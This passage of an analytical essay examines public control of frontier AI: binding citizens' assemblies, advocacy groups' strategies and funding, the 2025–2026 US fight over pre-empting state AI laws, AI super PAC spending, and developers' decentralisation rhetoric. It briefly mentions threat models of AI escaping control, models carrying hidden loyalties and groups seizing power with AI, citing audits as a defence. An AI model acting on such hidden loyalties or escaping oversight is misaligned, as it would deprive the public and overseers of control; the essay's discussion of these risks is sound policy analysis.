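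Some decisions will remain unsuitable for a large public meeting. An assembly can't examine the details of a biological weapon to decide whether a model should explain them. It could still decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the secret testing to inspectors, as a legislature sets safety standards for aircraft without checking the engines.

### What a binding version would need

A binding assembly would need a law or an enforceable contract obliging the developer to act on its decisions. It would also have to choose its questions independently of the company, which is possible in practice. According to PDIS, a Taiwanese government archive of Tang's talks, an exercise with OpenAI began with a survey in which 1,000 Americans jointly set the agenda for an online discussion. The organisers would also need money that didn't come from the developers they were judging.

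Bachmann and colleagues would have people agree on what to measure, and on the result a system must achieve, before development begins, because a developer that has already spent billions of dollars on a model will press hard to release it. The system could go into use only if it met those thresholds, and each new use would need its own decision. That would be manageable for software that screens job applicants but not for a general chatbot with thousands of uses, so legislators would have to reserve the procedure for the most serious uses.

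The assembly could set a threshold by taking the median of its members' answers. Suppose five people say that the highest acceptable rate of wrong medical answers is 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 20%. The average is 6%, but the median is 3%. If the last person says 100% instead to influence the result, the average rises to 22% while the median stays at 3%. The median also avoids cycles, provided that everyone prefers numbers closer to their own choice.

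Independent inspectors would then have to test the finished model and publish whether it had passed. A regulator, or a body like OpenAI's foundation, would also need the authority to stop a release. Fines would work only if they exceeded what a developer gained by disobeying, and $33,000 would not discourage a frontier developer. The Taiwanese bill also included the threat of suspending a platform's service, which a company would take more seriously.

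An assembly that could do all this would be powerful, so it would need limits. Its members should serve for short periods and publish the reasons for their decisions, and developers should be able to appeal. An elected legislature should be able to overrule the assembly openly, because its members would be chosen by lottery rather than elected. Assemblies would also have to meet regularly, since the models and public opinion change quickly. Tang told the companies that Taiwan aimed to hold at least two assemblies a year.

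The hardest question is which public should decide. People all over the world use Claude and ChatGPT, and 1,002 Americans can't speak for them. If each country held its own assembly, a developer might have to follow dozens of contradictory rules. It could easily adapt its chatbot's conversational style to each country, but it couldn't satisfy both an assembly that wanted a dangerous model trained and one that didn't. A small country could forbid the model at home and still suffer if someone used it for an attack from abroad.

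Countries have more freedom with models they build themselves. In 2023 Taiwan held public workshops in Taipei and Tainan and an online discussion on Polis to help write a constitution for TAIDE, a language model developed with government support. Officials could use what the public wrote without asking a company's permission, though the public still depended on them to use it.

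## How non-profit groups campaign for wider control

Legislators seldom pass laws that developers dislike, such as one making a citizens' assembly's decisions binding, unless someone presses them. Non-profit groups supply much of the pressure by publishing research, briefing journalists, writing to officials and trying to win over voters. They ask for different things because they disagree about what the danger is.

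### Three kinds of campaigner

The AI Now Institute, an American research and advocacy group, treats AI as a problem of corporate power. *Artificial Power*, its 2025 report, argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's power is good for society rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

AI Now hopes to recruit people who have no special interest in AI. It thinks the best-known warnings, about biased algorithms and human extinction, are often remote from people's lives. It would start with things they already resent, such as the electricity and water that data centres use, and companies' use of personal data to set individual customers' prices and workers' pay. AI Now would work with trade unions and environmental groups on these issues. It asks for "zero-trust" rules, which wouldn't rely on companies' good faith, and for public investment that isn't centred on AI.

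AI Now also has hopes for antitrust law, the law against monopolies. In 2025 it counted the American government's cases against Google and Meta among the major legal wins. By then, courts had found that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising. But the judge in the search case later declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and the government lost its case against Meta in November 2025.

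Its economic forecast has held up less well. AI Now called the industry a bubble and wrote that AI had no profitable uses and none on the horizon. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously since then. That growth doesn't show that they are profitable, but campaigners would be unwise to wait for the industry to collapse.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works to reduce extreme risks from technology, fears that a government could use AI to watch and control its people, that a company could become more powerful than any elected government, and that AI could escape everyone's control. FLI's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes a grant programme of up to $4 million that opened to applicants in 2024. FLI chose 13 projects, so the average grant can't have been much more than $300,000.

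Two of the recipients, the news organisations CalMatters and The Markup, plan to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. OpenMined, a software non-profit, plans a system in which publishers keep their own data and earn a fee each time an AI company queries it. The Center for AI Safety will invite research on open-weight models whose safeguards are hard to remove. Most of the grants pay for research or reporting, and their effect on the distribution of power will be hard to measure.

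Forethought and 80,000 Hours worry most about a small group using AI to take control of a country or more. They write for people who could prevent it from inside a laboratory or a government. Forethought recommends audits and shared access. 80,000 Hours also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that more governments could run advanced AI, and testing the documents that define a model's behaviour for gaps that might let the model help with a seizure of power. These measures don't need a mass movement, since developers can arrange steps such as audits themselves.

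| Campaigner | Main fear | Audience | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | Companies use AI to gain power over workers, customers and government | Unions, local groups and existing political movements | Antitrust action, limits on data centres, strict rules for companies |
| FLI | Companies, governments or AI itself take control | Researchers, journalists and non-profits, whom it funds | New ways to spread power without spreading dangerous AI |
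| Forethought and 80,000 Hours | A small group seizes power with AI | Specialists, officials and developers' staff | Audits, divided command, AI that obeys the law |

### Who pays for the work

The largest new source of money is Humanity AI, a group of ten American foundations including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla. According to Digital Watch's *Humanity AI launches $500M initiative to build a people-centred future*, they pledged $500 million over five years and planned to make their first grants in 2026. The money must also cover education, culture, employment and security, so only part of it will go to people working on who controls AI.

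In Europe, 17 foundations pool their money in the European AI & Society Fund. The fund's *Strategy 2026-2030* promises to "break the stranglehold of tech corporations". Some of the fund's grants are for particular subjects, such as climate and labour. Others are flexible, which lets a group drop its planned work when a government unexpectedly proposes a bad law.

Very little of this money goes to work on extreme, AI-driven concentration of power, the danger that worries Forethought. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem. As of September 2025 it knew of one public grant programme on the subject, worth $4 million and presumably FLI's.

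The European fund wants campaigners to be free of corporate ties, but that isn't always possible. Current AI, for example, takes money from Google DeepMind.

### Reaching the public

Long reports rarely reach anyone outside the field, so campaigners also use journalism, podcasts, films and events. The Future of Life Institute's *AI's Role in Reshaping Power Distribution* lists a podcast episode on the subject and a two-day conference in Boston, where 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters estimated how AI might affect the economy by 2030. The institute also supports the Windfall Trust, which hopes to build a worldwide safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI.

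AI Now points its readers to *I Live 400 Yards From Mark Zuckerberg's Massive Data Center*, a short film by the media organisation More Perfect Union. The film suits AI Now's approach because a family's house next to a building site is much easier to film than a hidden loyalty in a military computer.

Courses reach fewer people but teach them more. BlueDot Impact, for example, runs online courses on AI safety and governance. 80,000 Hours publishes advice for people considering a career in this work.

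Polls, such as the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, help campaigners persuade legislators that voters agree with them. But opinions can shift after discussion, as they did in Taiwan.

### The fight over state AI laws

Campaigners have used nearly all their methods of influencing government in the American dispute over state AI laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law pre-empts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it. Since 2025 the technology industry and the Trump administration have tried to pre-empt state laws on AI, which would take a share in governing AI away from fifty state legislatures.

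The industry complains that companies face too many different rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. CCIA estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

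The first attempt was a clause in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. State attorneys general from both parties and scores of consumer groups objected, as Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* recounts. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. House Republicans then tried and failed to put a similar one in the annual defence bill.

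The administration next tried to act without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department team solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied within days that a president can't abolish state laws.

In July 2026, EPIC used a more formal method, a public comment to a federal agency. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation could override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied on 31 July that the FTC had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Officials may ignore such a comment,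 but a state's lawyers can use its argument if the matter reaches court.

Campaigners can also write to a court directly by filing an amicus brief. When the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to search a mobile phone, it cited a brief by Alan Butler, who now runs EPIC.

The most serious attempt in Congress came in June 2026, when Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state regulation of AI development for three years. Some critics also thought its federal rules were too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

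Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, led much of the opposition. It held a press conference at which a law professor called the freeze undemocratic and a civil rights campaigner warned of discrimination in jobs and housing. It then released a letter from more than 200 state legislators in 42 states. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among the signatories. The next day a group of Massachusetts organisations, including Common Cause and the Disability Law Center, sent Trahan their own letter. She was a sensible target because the draft had only two authors and she needed the support of progressives at home.

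Trahan replied that states would lose less than her critics feared. She said federal law would cover how developers build models, while states could still regulate how people use them and punish discrimination or deception. The state legislators thought this division would fail in practice. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) quotes their view that the freeze would cover laws about models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse images. They also expected companies to use the clause in court against laws Congress never meant it to cover.

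Trahan had already told reporters on 9 June that the draft was open to changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte introduced on 23 July, was much narrower, and she proposed a further concession on 19 November.

| Proposal | What it would do to state AI laws |
|---|---|
| Clause in the budget bill, 2025 | Stop all state regulation of AI for ten years |
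| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Freeze state regulation of AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new state duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Trahan's revised outline, November 2026 | Override state laws only if they protect people less than the federal law does |

The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and sixteen times the amount used to train the larger Apertus model, so a public project the size of Apertus would be exempt from the federal duties.

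Trahan calls her latest version "floor preemption". Suppose federal law gave developers ten days to report a serious accident. A state could require a report within three days, but federal law would override a state rule that allowed thirty. A state law that allowed thirty days but made every report public would be harder to compare with the federal one. Somebody, probably a judge, would have to decide which law protected people more.

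As of late November, Trahan had not released the full text of this version of the bill. Its chances in the House improve in January, when Democrats take control. It would still need the Senate's approval and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is nearly the opposite of a federal minimum that states may exceed.

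### What the campaign achieved

The proposals became weaker each time opponents attacked them, which is fairly good evidence that the opposition worked. The Democrats' victory in November may well explain the last concession, which came about two weeks later, but it can't explain all of them, because Trahan and Obernolte had already narrowed their bill in July.

The non-profits' contribution is harder to measure. State legislators and attorneys general have their own reasons to defend their powers, and many would have objected without help. ARI gathered their objections into one letter and published it while the authors were still revising the draft. Probably neither the groups nor the legislators would have done as well alone. Congress can dismiss a complaint from an advocacy group more easily than one from 98 Republican legislators.

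States that keep the right to regulate AI may still use it badly or back down. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notifying people, and EPIC complained that it dropped many of the safety and testing requirements. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a committee hearing in March and asked the governor for a veto in May, but he signed it.

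There is also a reasonable democratic argument for pre-emption. If California sets a rule that every developer follows, people in Ohio live under it without having elected anyone who wrote it, whereas Congress represents both states. The argument would be stronger if Congress had passed strong laws of its own. A federal floor would answer part of it by giving Ohio a minimum level of protection that its own representatives helped to set.

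Local campaigns against data centres have had more obvious success. AI Now noted in 2025 that activists in Chile and the Netherlands had won pauses in construction, and it advised others to press local governments. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November 2026.

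These votes are binding, unlike the companies' consultations, and a frontier developer can't grow without data centres. But a town that can refuse a building has no say in how the computers inside are used, and the company may find another town. If enough towns refused, companies that already own data centres would benefit because those centres would become more valuable. The voters may also have cared more about their electricity bills than about who controls AI.

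Americans are increasingly uncomfortable with AI's effects on jobs, energy bills and society, according to an NPR report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026). Campaigners are only partly responsible for this. People also notice layoffs and higher bills, and AI companies' leaders have told them that AI could replace workers or kill everyone.

### Outspent, but not always outvoted

The non-profit groups have far less money than the industry. Some of the industry's money goes into super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of federal rules that would override state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

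| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's grants on power concentration | Up to $4 million | Projects of up to three years |
| Humanity AI's pledge, for all its causes | $500 million | Five years |
| Raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates | $125 million | Second half of 2025 |
| Spent by AI super PACs on both sides in congressional races | $79 million | 2026 elections |

The figure for Leading the Future's fundraising comes from NOTUS (2026), a political news site. At that rate, the network would have taken about six days to raise the cost of FLI's whole programme.

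The side that wants more regulation has rich backers too. By late June, super PACs that favour AI safety had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, while those that favour the industry had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the safety money came through a network called Public First. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit arm, on condition that none of it go to elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

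This makes Public First an awkward ally for people who want to reduce the power of frontier developers. It campaigns for stronger safeguards, which might well make AI safer but wouldn't necessarily give anyone else a share in controlling it. A group with so much of Anthropic's money is also unlikely to campaign to break up the company.

The two networks, Public First and Leading the Future, spent more than $20 million on one Democratic congressional primary in New York, and neither gained much. Public First supported Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, which opposed him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

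In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". By then the networks had become cautious. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

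A super PAC's success rate can hide results like these, because the group can raise it by spending small sums on candidates who are going to win anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) analysed Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI networks. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

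Voters can defeat a well-funded industry, at least when they already dislike it. Money may still have effects that don't show up in election results. White argues that much of Fairshake's influence came from legislators' fear of it. A legislator who expects to face a well-funded opponent may quietly drop a bill. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. Companies also have lobbyists and technical staff who can help officials write rules all year round, whereas a small non-profit may have one person covering the whole subject.

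### Whether to spread AI or restrain it

The groups that want wider control disagree about what people should have more control over. Mozilla and EleutherAI signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights. ControlAI wants nobody to build superintelligence. AI Now wants to shrink the industry and thinks talk of superintelligence mainly helps the companies that hope to build it.

FLI tries to take a middle position. It told applicants that it would probably not fund projects that dismissed the need for safety or treated "democratization" as just making AI widely available. It doubts that open models would do much to spread power, because technology companies grew enormous even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives. It wanted to fund work on, among other subjects, how to decentralise AI governance and still stop dangerous systems from spreading.

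If one group asks for open weights and another for a ban, a legislator could use the disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. But the groups don't need the same long-term goal to cooperate on a particular law. The fight over state laws brought together consumer advocates, civil rights groups, people worried about advanced AI and conservatives who dislike federal power, because each expected to use state legislatures for its own purposes.

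Non-profits that disagree about open weights can most easily form alliances to oppose a proposal. Writing a bill together would be harder, since they would have to decide whether it should make powerful models easier or harder to get. They could probably agree, without settling that dispute, that outside inspectors should see what the frontier developers are building. AI Now objects to companies' control of information, Forethought wants audits for hidden loyalties, and FLI pays journalists to investigate developers.

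### Plans that could make things worse

80,000 Hours worries that campaigning can also do harm by giving ambitious people ideas about seizing power. To reduce the danger, it suggests that campaigners choose work that would be hard for such people to misuse. A method for detecting hidden loyalties, for example, helps an auditor much more than a plotter, whereas a detailed plan for a coup might help both. It also suggests that campaigners take advice from people with good judgement, and work on something else if they can't get that advice.

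80,000 Hours also recommends calmer language. It thinks "power concentration" will provoke less resistance than "power grabs", because a company that feels accused may fight a measure it would otherwise accept.

AI Now's strategy needs the opposite. It tells readers that they are in "a fight about power, not progress" and calls the heads of technology companies oligarchs, because people seldom join a movement against something abstract. Both approaches are reasonable for their audiences. Executives are more likely to agree to an audit if campaigners haven't insulted them, and workers are unlikely to attend a public meeting about governance structures. But executives can read AI Now's reports too, which may make them less willing to cooperate with the quieter campaign. AI Now's approach could also help that campaign, because a company that fears a hostile law may become more willing to accept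 a moderate one.

A campaign can also backfire if it blocks too much. If opponents of pre-emption had blocked every federal bill, they would have kept the state laws but left most Americans without any federal rules for frontier developers. They did better by changing Trahan's bill instead. She argued in June that Congress urgently needed to act that year, and the floor she now proposes would let it act without removing stronger protections.

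### When companies adopt the language

Frontier developers now talk about spreading power almost as often as their critics do. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg calls an extreme concentration of power "inherently problematic" and says that the way to a good future is to deliver superintelligence to everyone. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

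This is a good argument against letting one person keep the best AI, but it applies less easily to weapons. In a courtroom the two sides argue in turn under a judge, and the better case has a chance to win, whereas someone can release a virus without giving the other side a chance to respond. Zuckerberg accepts that biological risks call for more humility because there are few precedents, but he warns that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads towards centralisation.

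Under Meta's proposal, billions of people would get a free personal AI agent, and those who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an automatic auction. When computing power was scarce, richer people would presumably get more of it. Zuckerberg offers people the use of these agents, but not a vote on what the agents may do or a share in owning them. He controls a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of stock. If everyone's AI lawyer came from the same company, that company would have a good deal of power over the courts.

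According to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* (2026), OpenAI published five principles on 26 April, with democratisation first. It promised to resist any concentration of control over AI, including its own, and to have democratic processes settle key decisions. Critics replied that OpenAI had embraced decentralisation only after raising more than $110 billion and securing a dominant position.

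OpenAI's promise to defer to democratic processes came late but may still be sincere, so it is better to judge it by what the company and its leaders do. When OpenAI consulted the public in 2025, it kept the right to reject the answers. Its president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to a network that wants to override AI laws passed by elected state legislatures. The donations are his own, and he may believe that Congress should decide, but they are hard to reconcile with the company's promise.

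Campaigners have also accused the companies of hypocrisy on safety. In August 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen condemned AI companies for warning the public about cyberattacks after helping to block regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

Campaigners gain some advantage when a developer repeats their words, because they can ask it to keep its promises. The coalitions that challenged OpenAI's restructuring did this with its founding purpose, which charity law made enforceable. Neither Meta's essay nor OpenAI's principles creates a comparable legal duty. Campaigners would have to get the promises into a law or a contract before they could hold the companies to them.
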